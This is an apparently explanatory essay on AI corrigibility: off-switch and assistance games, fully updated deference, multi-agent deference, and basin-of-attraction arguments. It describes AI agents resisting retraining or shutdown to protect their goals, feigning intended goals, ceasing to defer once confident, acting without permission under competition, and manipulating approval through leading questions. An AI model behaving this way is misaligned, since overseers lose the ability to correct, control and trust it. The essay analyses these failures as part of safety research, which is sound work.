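# AI agents that defer to an overseer, and whether their corrigibility survives competition between developers

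## What are overseer-referring goals, and why ask how they fare under competition?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages and sometimes spending money. The person or organisation it answers to is its overseer. An agent is corrigible if it accepts and assists correction by its overseer, including retraining and shutdown. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s because they doubted that developers would get a very capable agent's goals right at the first attempt, and they had general reasons to think that an agent with the wrong goals would try to keep them. One response is to give the agent a goal that refers to the overseer, such as finding out what the overseer wants or acting as the overseer would approve. Most work on such designs considers a single agent and a single overseer. In practice, several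 developers sell agents to the same customers, and an agent that waits for permission takes up time that a rival's agent may save.

Suppose two hypothetical firms sell coding agents, and a customer wants an agent to move an online shop's order records to a new database. Firm A's agent writes the code and tests it on a copy of the data, then shows the customer's engineer what it plans to do and waits for approval before changing the live system. Firm B's agent does the same preparation but makes the change without asking. Firm A's customer loses an hour if the engineer is at lunch, while Firm B's customer loses the shop's refund records if the code has a fault that deletes them and that the engineer would have caught.

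Deference means waiting for the overseer's decision when the agent could act alone. It overlaps with corrigibility, but an agent can have one without the other. Firm B's agent might act without waiting for approval yet halt the moment the engineer tells it to, although by then the damage may be done. Suppose that Firm B trained its agent only on finished tasks, so that nothing in the training favours an interruption that leaves a task unfinished. Each agent has more than one overseer. The customer's engineer approves or stops particular changes, while the firm that built the agent can retrain or withdraw it.

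### Why a fixed goal works against correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) brought the term into the technical literature. It defines a system as corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The words "regard as" make the overseer's view of what needs fixing the relevant one, whether or not the agent agrees. The definition has four parts. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive the people making those attempts. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve the overseer's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any new agent it creates has to be corrigible too. Firm A's agent would fail the second part if it stopped on command but edited the error log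 to make its work look better. It would fail the fourth if it started a helper process that ignored the stop command.

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly. His corrigible agent actively helps its overseer find out whether they built the right system, stay informed about what the agent is doing, clarify their own preferences and remain in effective control. An agent that only tolerates being switched off falls well short of this. His argument that corrigible agents tend to improve depends on the broader sense, because it applies only to agents that help find their own faults.

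Developers have a reason to want corrigible agents because of how they train them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* gives the example of a coding agent. Rewarding the agent for completing tasks will probably leave it with a scattered collection of goals loosely centred on completing tasks, much as evolution left people with many drives only loosely centred on having children. Developers then look for situations in which the agent behaves badly and train the bad behaviour away, case by case. This may or may not work, but it has little chance if the agent hides its bad behaviour or pretends that training has fixed it.

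The reason to expect such resistance goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Self-protection is one of them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess while turned off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. The argument assumes only that the agent can foresee being turned off and ranks its options by how much good chess they lead to, so it applies even to an agent with no survival instinct or malice.

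A similar argument applies to changes to the goal itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent somehow acquiring the goal of burning books. The change would be a disaster by the standard of the agent's current goal, because everything it did afterward would work against that goal. So the agent has reason to protect its current goal from change.

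Soares and colleagues applied this to the people who built the agent. Suppose Firm B gave its agent the goal of closing as many work tickets as possible, then realised that it should have asked for tickets closed without breaking anything, and prepares to retrain it. The agent may understand that the firm always meant the second goal, but it still evaluates the retraining by the goal it has, and retraining would mean fewer closed tickets. It therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, and one way to do so is to look as if it already had the goal the firm intended.

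Soares and colleagues thought that penalizing an agent for deception was a poor fix, because it leaves the agent's original motive to deceive in place and rewards it for finding ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They thought a good design would never give the agent that motive.

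This is why corrigibility is called anti-natural. The term comes from Yudkowsky (2022). *AGI Ruin* describes corrigibility as "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", that is, to choosing actions by their effects. Yudkowsky reported that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including himself, had looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown but does not seek it, and had not found one. His analogy is training a system that has already learned arithmetic from many examples to answer 555 when asked for 222 plus 222. The training might hold on problems like the ones it covered, but Yudkowsky expects it to fail on new ones, because everything else the system has learned favors the right sum. Calling corrigibility anti-natural is therefore a weaker claim than calling it impossible. It means that capable goal-directed agents tend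 away from corrigibility by default, and that the tendency gets stronger as they get better at pursuing goals.

### Goals that point to the overseer

All of this assumes that the agent's goal describes some state of the world, such as chess games played or tickets closed, and that the overseer is only a possible obstacle to it. With an overseer-referring goal, what counts as success depends on the overseer's preferences or approval.

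An agent doing the database job could have the goal of getting all the records into the new database, or the goal of doing with the records what the engineer would approve. If the engineer orders a stop halfway through, an agent with the first goal has a reason to carry on, since half the records are still in the old place. The second goal gives no such reason, because the engineer no longer approves of carrying on. More generally, resisting the overseer does not serve a goal that is about what the overseer wants.

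Omohundro had noticed that an agent whose goals refer to its own goals might not protect them, but he treated this as an obscure exception. Christiano suspects that it will be the norm for powerful AI, as he thinks it is for people. An overseer has preferences about whether the agent guards its goals against modification, and an agent that acts on the overseer's preferences will act on those too.

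However, a goal can refer to people and still leave an agent resistant to correction. Soares and colleagues describe an agent designed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, but unsure what produces it. Its developers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent might instead study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Although the agent is uncertain, its goal contains a fixed theory of what is good for people and gives the overseers no authority to revise it.

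Two families of design try to do better. One is the assistance game, in which the human and the machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed under simplifying assumptions that such a machine gains if it lets the human keep control of its off switch. Firm A's agent, built this way, reasons that the engineer might know something about the refund records that it does not, so it treats a no from the engineer as useful evidence of what the engineer wants.

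The other family is what Christiano calls act-based agents, which choose each act according to the overseer's short-term preferences about that act. One variety, the approval-directed agent, takes the action that the overseer would rate most highly. An act-based version of Firm A's agent stops when told to because the engineer prefers that it stop. Christiano stresses that the agent needs no new evidence and no delicate balance of incentives to do this.

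*Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a post that defends the idea but rejects the training scheme Christiano paired with it, explains why such an agent need not trick the overseer into approving. If the agent aimed at a high rating later, it could get one by deceiving the engineer. If the engineer's present judgement evaluates the plan, deception scores badly because the engineer would object to being deceived. No engineer could review every plan that a coding agent considers, so a working system would need a learned stand-in for the engineer's judgement. The post leaves open what happens when the stand-in and the engineer disagree.

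The two kinds of agent may look identical to a customer, because both show the engineer the change and wait. But the first defers because it lacks information and the second because the overseer prefers deference, and either reason can stop applying while the other still holds.

Suppose the agent has moved a thousand databases for the same engineer, who has said yes every time. The assistance-game agent now has little to learn by asking, so even a small downside to waiting could lead it to go ahead. The act-based agent keeps asking for as long as the engineer prefers to be in the loop. If the engineer gets tired of the prompts and wants them to stop, the act-based agent should stop at once, because it was asking only to satisfy that preference. The assistance-game agent will take the complaint into account, but if it is still unsure about a high-stakes decision, it may judge one more question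 worth the annoyance. An assistance-game agent can therefore become less deferential as it learns more, while an act-based agent can stop deferring when its overseers no longer want to be consulted. Competition may encourage both changes, since developers compete to build agents that know more and customers in a hurry want fewer interruptions.

### The ball in the bowl

Designers will not hit either target exactly. Whether a near miss is good enough depends on what happens to the agent afterwards. Christiano describes this using a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a process moves to the same end state. For example, a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, but it rolls away if released outside the rim. The inside of the bowl is the basin, and the wider it is, the less precisely the ball has to be placed.

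Christiano compares an agent to a ball in a bowl, with full corrigibility at the bottom. A nearly corrigible agent can tell that its overseer would want its remaining faults fixed, so it helps to fix them, both in itself and in the systems it helps to build. If he is right, developers need only make an agent corrigible enough for this process to start. He concedes that some small changes to an agent would still throw it out of the bowl, but he hopes designers can make those changes unlikely. Anyone who thinks corrigibility is anti-natural will doubt that nearly corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible at all.

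Gravity acts on each ball separately, so the picture contains nothing about how many balls are in the bowl and how many are elsewhere.

### One agent, or all of them

Whether one agent will stay corrigible through its own reasoning, its retraining and its successors is a separate question from whether corrigible agents will keep their share of all the systems people deploy. It is easy to assume that a yes to the first implies a yes to the second.

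Suppose the two firms start with a hundred customers each. Firm A's agents are well inside the basin, and with every version they get a little better at flagging their own mistakes. But stopping to ask questions adds to the oversight cost, which is the time, money and lost output that deference and human review impose on whoever deploys the system. Most migrations go well, so most customers notice the waiting but never see an accident that a question would have prevented. Over three years, eighty of Firm A's customers move to Firm B. The corrigible share of the market falls from a half to a tenth, even though no agent has become less corrigible.

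Firm B could even copy an existing product instead of building its own from scratch. A commenter under *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* said that if a developer limits an AI's intelligence to make it safer, someone will copy the design and remove the limit. A permission step is much easier to remove than a limit on intelligence, and in some products it may be a single setting.

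Omohundro had already argued that economic competition pushes agents toward rational behaviour, because rivals find and exploit their irrational habits. Firm A's agent loses customers for a different reason. It has no irrational habit to exploit, since waiting for the engineer is exactly the right thing to do by the standard of its own goal. Its customers choose by another standard, so making it reason better would not bring them back. Whether this sorting among products counts as natural selection depends on conditions that a software market may or may not meet.

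The answers can also differ in the opposite way. Suppose that one of Firm B's agents wipes a large retailer's records, the news spreads, and customers move to Firm A until it has nine tenths of the market. Suppose too that Firm A's agents have drifted over successive versions, and the latest still asks before each change but has learned to word its questions so that engineers say yes. Agents sold as deferential have won the market, but they no longer defer in the way customers were paying for. Counting products with a permission step would not reveal this. Only close study of Firm A's agent from one version to the next could, though in the earlier story such study would have found nothing wrong with the agents and would not have shown that customers were leaving.

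## Why does an agent that is unsure what people want defer to them, and when does it stop?

In an assistance game, the human and the machine share a payoff that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. "Inverse" means the machine works backwards from a person's actions to what that person wants. Another group had arrived at the idea independently, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025).

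*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell drew from this work, which he co-authored. The principles are that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

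### The off-switch game, move by move

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The agent is considering one action, such as switching the shop over to the new database. Let U be the action's value to the overseer compared with doing nothing, so U is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The overseer knows U but can't give the agent a formula for it, and the agent has only a probability distribution over U.

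The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the overseer, and both players get a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, and both get 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the overseer to either allow it or switch the agent off, with the same payoffs of U and 0.

A rational overseer lets the agent go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore pays U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). On average, the agent expects E[max(U, 0)] from waiting. If it decides alone, it has to choose between acting, which pays E[U] on average, and switching itself off, which pays 0. The value of deferring is the difference:

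E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This value is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The value is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might help but might also do harm. If the agent expects the action to help on average, the value equals the chance of harm multiplied by the average size of that harm, which is the expected loss that the overseer would prevent.

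The argument depends on the overseer's choice tracking U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the overseer with a bolt of lightning. Lightning might also switch the agent off, but it would do so whether the action was good or bad, so the agent has no reason to leave itself open to it.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so its best guess is that the action is worth doing. The average payoff from waiting is Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and φ is its density. The value of deferring is this payoff minus 1, the payoff the agent expects from acting at once.

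| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Chance that the action does harm | Value of deferring | Value after a charge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.046 |

The agent's best guess is the same in every row, and only its confidence changes. The value of deferring falls much faster than the standard deviation, because a more confident agent expects both fewer harmful actions and less harm from each.

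An agent can move down this table just by doing its job. Suppose it makes the same kind of change many times, and each finished job gives it a reading of U whose random error has a standard deviation of 2. If it starts at the top row and the readings average 1, it reaches the middle row after three jobs and the bottom row after fifteen. At the bottom row, asking a question is worth about a hundredth of what it was at the start.

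Yet in the original game the agent would keep asking as long as it had any doubt about the sign of U, because asking carries no penalty. The last column adds a penalty of 0.05 for each consultation, an illustrative figure that does not appear in the original paper. It represents the engineer's time and the delay, and equals a twentieth of what the agent expects the action to be worth. With this penalty, the agent still defers at a standard deviation of 1 but acts without asking at 0.5, with the switch at about 0.85. To keep the agent asking at 0.5, the developer would have to reduce the penalty to below about 0.004.

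Learning and the burden of oversight together make an agent defer less. As the agent learns what people want, asking them becomes less useful, until the benefit of a question is smaller than the burden it puts on the overseer. If the agent's belief is accurate, the overseer is then better off not being consulted, so the agent isn't misbehaving when it stops asking.

Benavoli and colleagues treat the penalty for deferring more generally. The human first sends the agent a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The agent estimates the human's preferences from these and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Each message carries a penalty, and deferring takes one more message. They prove that an agent with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain agent defers only if the expected benefit of what it would learn is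 greater than the penalty for the extra message. They advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise the agent for communicating.

They describe an agent that doesn't defer as one that disables its off switch, because the original game has only one move for bypassing the overseer, which covers both going ahead without asking and disabling the switch. A developer can separate the two. If each question lowers the agent's payoff, the agent has a reason to stop asking. That doesn't by itself give it a reason to interfere with an engineer who notices the job halfway through and tells it to stop. The agent receives that instruction without having to ask, and it may carry new information about U.

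A developer could try to preserve deference by keeping an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who sells an agent to customers with varying preferences, and found that the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its value to the customer, and the loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from. The researchers concluded that giving agents a reason to accept oversight will probably get harder as the agents' decisions get more complex.

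Too little uncertainty is an easier mistake to make. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent received 30 noisy comparisons from a simulated human. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences, which they treat as equivalent to using a neural network, never deferred. Agents that also tracked how far off the estimate might be deferred in some of the simulations, and the choice of approximation method made little difference.

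### Overseers who make mistakes

Real overseers sometimes block good actions and approve bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a small child to preschool with no adult on board. Nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and would learn almost nothing from the child pressing the switch.

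An overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake can be modelled as approving an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the overseer and β measures proneness to error. When β is close to 0, the overseer almost always approves good actions and blocks bad ones. When β is very large, the overseer chooses almost at random. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that an agent whose belief about U is normally distributed with variance σ² defers to this overseer exactly when the absolute value of the belief's mean is no more than σ²/(2β).

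For the agent in the table, whose mean is 1, this condition quickly becomes stricter as the standard deviation falls. At a standard deviation of 2, the agent defers to any overseer with a β of up to 2. At 1, the limit is 0.5, and an overseer with that β approves an action worth −1 about 12% of the time. At 0.5, the limit is 0.125, and an overseer with that β approves the same action about three times in ten thousand. Each halving of the standard deviation cuts the limit to a quarter. As the agent becomes more certain over a year, it may therefore stop deferring to an engineer it deferred to in the first month, even if the engineer's judgment hasn't got worse.

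*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions that the agent's beliefs are normally distributed and that human error follows a particular pattern. It models an error-prone human as a rational one who, with some probability, has the opposite preferences. The agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each case. Deferring is better than acting if the expected harm the human would prevent is greater than the expected benefit the human would wrongly block.

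Suppose 95% of migrations are good and gain 1 each, while 5% are bad and lose 10 each. If an engineer catches 80% of the bad ones, asking them first prevents an average loss of 0.4 per migration. If they also block 10% of the good ones, asking forgoes an average gain of 0.095, so the agent should still ask. If the engineer becomes less attentive and catches fewer than 19% of the bad migrations while still blocking 10% of the good ones, the agent does better by acting alone. If the engineer approves everything, asking doesn't change the outcome, so even the slightest downside to asking makes acting alone better.

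Human error also makes the result depend on how the agent treats risk. If the overseer is perfectly rational and asking has no downside, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives in every possible case, so it is acceptable even to an agent that doesn't judge options by their average outcome. But an overseer who makes mistakes might approve a disastrous action, so waiting can turn out worse than switching off, and an agent that judged each option by its worst outcome would switch itself off.

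### When the agent's model of the overseer is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. If its standard deviation is 0.5 when the evidence warrants 2, it will skip a question worth 0.40 to avoid a charge of 0.05, and will calculate that this was the right choice.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can do something similar. A machine has to choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows. In 10% of cases the programmers got a sign wrong when they entered these payoffs, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

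The faulty machine is still uncertain about the human's preference, but it now prefers the risky action either way, so nothing the human tells it can change what it does. In 5% of games, the sign error coincides with the bad outcome and the human loses 50. The average loss is therefore 2.5 per game, more than the human could ever win. Giving the human a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no more reason to obey the button than any other instruction.

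Carey compares this with a machine whose programmers have hard-coded it to shut down on command. The human can tell the machine to take the safe action and shut it down if it goes for the risky one. This earns 0.9 on average. But it fails if the machine can avoid the point where the human could shut it down, since a faulty machine expects to lose by being stopped. If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, the working version shuts down too. A reward just large enough to make the machine indifferent works if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button would leave it slightly better off, for example by letting it use the button's parts for something else.

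None of this contradicts the theorems in the original work, because they assume that the agent has the beliefs a correct model would produce. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where something has gone wrong with the agent. He argues that obedience to shutdown should depend on a weaker assumption, such as the developers having correctly built one small module they can check.

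*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent several separate objectives in strict order of priority, rather than relying on its uncertainty about what people want. The paper includes a proof that, across a class of environments in which agents can be shut down or can tamper with their own rewards, no single reward for the agent to maximise will meet all the conditions for corrigibility that it takes from Soares and colleagues. With separate objectives, the safety objectives rule out certain actions before the agent considers the reward for its task, so a penalty for consulting the overseer would not weaken its deference as long as the penalty counts only against the task. But the developers would still have to specify the safety objectives correctly.

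### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a deeper objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. If an agent defers because the overseer knows something it doesn't, it can remove that reason by learning what the overseer knows. Once it has learned all it can, it has "fully updated" and can pursue its best estimate of the goal without asking anyone.

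Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates how deference can end with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its developers meant it to want what people want, but it picked up only the concern for colour. When they try to shut it down, they might point out that they know the right colour and it doesn't. The AI asks what the colour is, hears that it is red, and no longer needs them. Even before it learns the colour, it has a reason to avoid being shut down if it expects to find out later.

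The one-round game hides this possibility, because an agent that is shut down in the only round has no later rounds to lose. When the game continues, an agent that is shut down also loses everything it could have learned and done afterwards. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) identifies the single round as one of three assumptions that the result is sensitive to, along with human rationality and free feedback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a version of the problem. In their game, the agent can learn about U only from the overseer's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide.

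Russell replied in Astral Codex Ten that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every possibility except paperclips in a few colours. A properly designed agent would begin with a broad range of possibilities and narrow them down gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. Russell also argued that carrying on while continuing to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch argument applies to it too unless the agent is sure that it is harmless. He added that if the agent's final estimate of human preferences were slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

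Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops deferring once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that by then, any learning rule people currently know how to write would have led it to an estimate far from real human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people didn't need to correct, which is different from one that lets them correct it.

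According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no further evidence would correct. This seems right, and it explains why the objection is much stronger when combined with Carey's. The agent defers less as it learns. Its mistakes also shrink if its starting assumptions allow for the truth, but otherwise it stops deferring while it is still wrong. With his 99.9%, Russell also assumes that a small error in the estimate means a small loss, whereas Christiano thinks that even small errors about values can turn such an agent into an adversary.

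The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone could build such an agent with current methods. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten reported the sceptics' view that assistance games had no natural place in the training of modern AI systems, and Russell's reply that future systems might not rely on deep learning alone. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 system called AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. It provided effective help in the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. That weakens the claim that nobody knows how to build such an agent at all. It does less to answer Yudkowsky, because a very large set of goals can still leave out the right one, and human values are much harder to enumerate than goals in Minecraft.

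### When the agent knows things that the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an agent might then bypass a perfectly rational overseer, even though they share the same payoff and there is no penalty for asking.

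The main example is an assistant that has code for deleting files. The owner's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the owner knows which. The code suits either the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Code that matches the system is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails without doing damage and is worth −1. New code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5. All four combinations are equally likely.

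If the assistant always asks, the owner can't tell which code it has. An owner with the old system would lose on average by saying yes, so they say no, while an owner with the new system says yes. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the owner can infer from being asked that the code is new, and an owner with the old system knows to refuse. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, and no other arrangement does as well.

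The obvious fix is for the assistant to say which code it has. Garber and colleagues confirm that if the agent can tell the overseer everything it has observed, the pair loses nothing by having the agent always defer. But if the agent can communicate only part of what it has observed, letting it say more can reduce deference. In some games they constructed, adding one possible message takes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the overseer better information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the owner knows only the first digit of the version number. If the owner knows the full number, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

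A coding agent's communication is probably limited by the engineer's attention. The agent could describe every line of a large change, but an engineer who reads only a short summary is in the same position as the owner who gets few messages. At the other extreme, Garber and colleagues show that an agent that observes everything the overseer observes can do just as well by never deferring. This agent is like the fully updated agent, but it must know the relevant facts the overseer knows as well as the overseer's preferences. An agent that perfectly understands what the engineer wants might still need to ask whether the shop has a sale starting at noon.

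### Two agents under one overseer

Agrawal and colleagues also examined whether agents that would defer when working alone still defer when working side by side. They assume that an agent loses nothing by asking. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who sometimes makes mistakes can stop either one. If both campaigns run, one gets 40% of the firm's budget and the other gets 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money.

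If the other agent is switched off, each agent slightly prefers to wait for the manager, with an expected payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. When both are on, the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, and launching its own removes that risk.

This doesn't happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, because then one agent's choice doesn't affect what the other's is worth. But a small departure from that can be enough. For example, if an agent's belief has a standard deviation of 1 and the overseer has a β of 1, the agent defers as long as the mean of its belief is no more than 0.5. An agent whose action has an expected value of 0.4 would therefore defer if it were alone. If the other agent is going ahead and the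 two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15, the expected value of its own action rises to 0.55, and it stops deferring. The agents in this model all answer to the same overseer, and Agrawal and colleagues expect greater difficulties when they answer to different ones.

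## Why might an almost corrigible agent become more corrigible?

An assistance-game agent tends to defer less as it learns, and it may stop deferring while it is still wrong about its overseer. The agent in Christiano's 2017 argument should instead become easier to correct.

### Christiano's argument, step by step

Christiano called his own essay rambling and "not at all formal". Put in order, his reasoning runs as follows:

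1. The agent chooses each act by the overseer's short-term preferences about that act.
2. Those preferences cover correction too. The overseer wants the agent to stop on command, to be truthful about what it is doing and to leave the overseer in control.
3. Even a rough model of the overseer is enough to predict these wishes.
4. Even a rough model also implies that the overseer would like the model to get better.
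5. So an agent that misunderstands the overseer in many ways will still help the overseer to find and correct the misunderstandings.
6. When it builds another agent, it will try to build one that serves the overseer's actual preferences, including any that it has got wrong itself.

If all six steps hold, the errors shrink from one version to the next, and developers only have to start with an agent close enough to corrigible for steps 3 and 4 to be true.

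Much of the argument depends on step 3. Firm A's coding agent might not know whether the engineer cares more about keeping every refund record or about finishing before the weekend, but it can still predict that an engineer who types "stop" wants it to stop. An approval-directed agent makes this prediction by estimating how happy the engineer would be with a proposed act. Christiano thinks that if an act appeals to the agent because it would mislead the engineer, the agent can easily predict that the engineer would object.

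Yudkowsky suggested that predicting what an overseer would object to only looks easy to humans. Christiano answered that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easier than coming up with the plan. An agent clever enough to deceive its overseer would therefore know that the overseer would object. He also expects agents to get better at these predictions as they get smarter, so developers should see plenty of evidence of this before the stakes are highest.

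This shows at most that the agent would know what the overseer wants. People who call corrigibility anti-natural tend to doubt step 1, that the agent would act on that knowledge. Christiano concedes part of their case. His reasoning mostly covers situations like those in training, and for other situations he relies on adversarial training, in which developers search for situations where the agent misbehaves and train it on those. He also grants that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of the learning itself.

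Step 6 extends the argument from a single agent to its successors. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their preferences. If an agent has a distorted version of what the overseer wants, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add their own. Christiano compares this to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is final. A corrigible agent knows that its version is only an approximation and that the overseer would want the next one to be closer. Christiano compares this case to walking along the bottom of a ravine, because errors tend to be corrected.

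This mattered for his training scheme, which joined many copies of an agent into a more capable compound system. Each time copies were joined, the system's values might shift a little. If the system keeps correcting small shifts, developers can stop worrying about each one and watch for the rarer change large enough to break corrigibility altogether.

### Why assistance-game agents may lack this property

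An assistance-game agent also wants to know more about its overseer, but Christiano thinks it doesn't qualify, because it pursues its own estimate of the overseer's values over the long run, and some error in how it forms that estimate is inevitable.

Suppose two agents overestimate how much an engineer cares about speed, and she wants to retrain them. The assistance-game agent interprets her request using the same faulty method that produced the error. If that method treats her complaints about lost records as passing irritation, the agent will predict that retraining would make it serve her real values less well. It then has a reason to resist her for what it believes is her own good. The act-based agent considers only whether she would approve of it blocking the retraining now. She wouldn't, and its mistake about speed doesn't affect that.

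The contrast is less sharp than Christiano makes it, though. A commenter under his essay argued that an assistance-game agent could have its own basin of attraction if it knew that people can't state their values accurately and rated low any outcome whose value it was unsure of. Such an agent would have good reason to seek correction. But this works only if the agent can come to consider that its way of learning might be at fault, which Carey's machine with the wrong sign could not do.

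### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a second version of the argument independently of the institute's agenda. In *0. CAST* (2024), he proposed Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), which means training an agent whose only goal is corrigibility. Such an agent aims to keep its overseer able to understand, correct and control it, and everything else it does has to follow from that aim.

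*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives examples of how an agent that aims only at corrigibility would behave. If told to draw cats, the agent treats the instruction as a correction to what it was doing before. It draws them because ignoring the correction would reduce the overseer's power to correct it. If it finds a refrigerator open, it shuts the door, because the overseer can reopen it but can't unspoil food, and then reports what it did. If told to throw out everything in the pantry, it would not be acting corrigibly if it gave the unexpired cans to a food bank, because however kind that was, it would be pursuing something other than the overseer's control.

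Harms wants corrigibility to be an agent's only goal because any other goal gives the agent something to protect. He describes corrigibility as almost the only goal that is useful without being self-protective. In 2024 he complained that the leading developers were training for a mixture of goals, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

Harms also rejects Christiano's first step. He thinks that training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences will not automatically make it corrigible. Such an agent, which Christiano calls act-based, can behave differently from the one Harms proposes when the overseer has no particular wish to be in control. Suppose the engineer overseeing the agent has never thought about log files. An act-based agent keeps a readable log if it predicts that she would like one, whereas Harms's agent keeps one because she could not check its work without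 it. If she told Harms's agent to stop logging, it would have reason to tell her first what she was giving up. It would then presumably obey, since obeying is part of being correctable.

The two accounts also differ on how the agent improves. Christiano's agent takes part in its own improvement because it predicts that the overseer wants a better version. In Harms's summary, almost-corrigible systems become corrigible "by being modified by their creators", and the agent helps because it has no flaw it wishes to keep. Harms also said that an almost-corrigible agent might become less corrigible as it learns, because corrigibility is anti-natural, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

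### Three processes under one name

The term "basin" now covers at least three different processes. In self-repair, the agent notices a fault in itself and fixes it. In successor design, the agent builds or trains a new system without the fault. In developer repair, people find the fault and retrain the agent, which doesn't interfere.

One version of Firm A's agent has learned to word its questions so that engineers say yes. In self-repair, the agent would notice that approval depends on its wording and switch to neutral questions. In successor design, it would discard examples with leading questions when preparing training data for the next version. In developer repair, the firm's testers would discover the pattern and retrain the agent, which would neither hide its logs nor behave better while they watched.

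An almost corrigible agent can repair a fault in itself only if the fault leaves it able to see the problem and motivated to fix it. To design a more corrigible successor, the agent also needs skill, and even if it sincerely wants to succeed, it may know no better than its developers how to train one. Repair by the developers requires the least from the agent, but it fails if they never find the fault or misunderstand it.

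Writers don't always distinguish between self-repair, successor design and developer repair. Christiano's steps are about what the agent will do, so they most directly support self-repair and successor design. Harms's 2024 summary describes developer repair. A year later, Potham and Harms described corrigibility as possibly "self-reinforcing" because the agent might find it useful to get better at empowering its overseer, which is self-repair.

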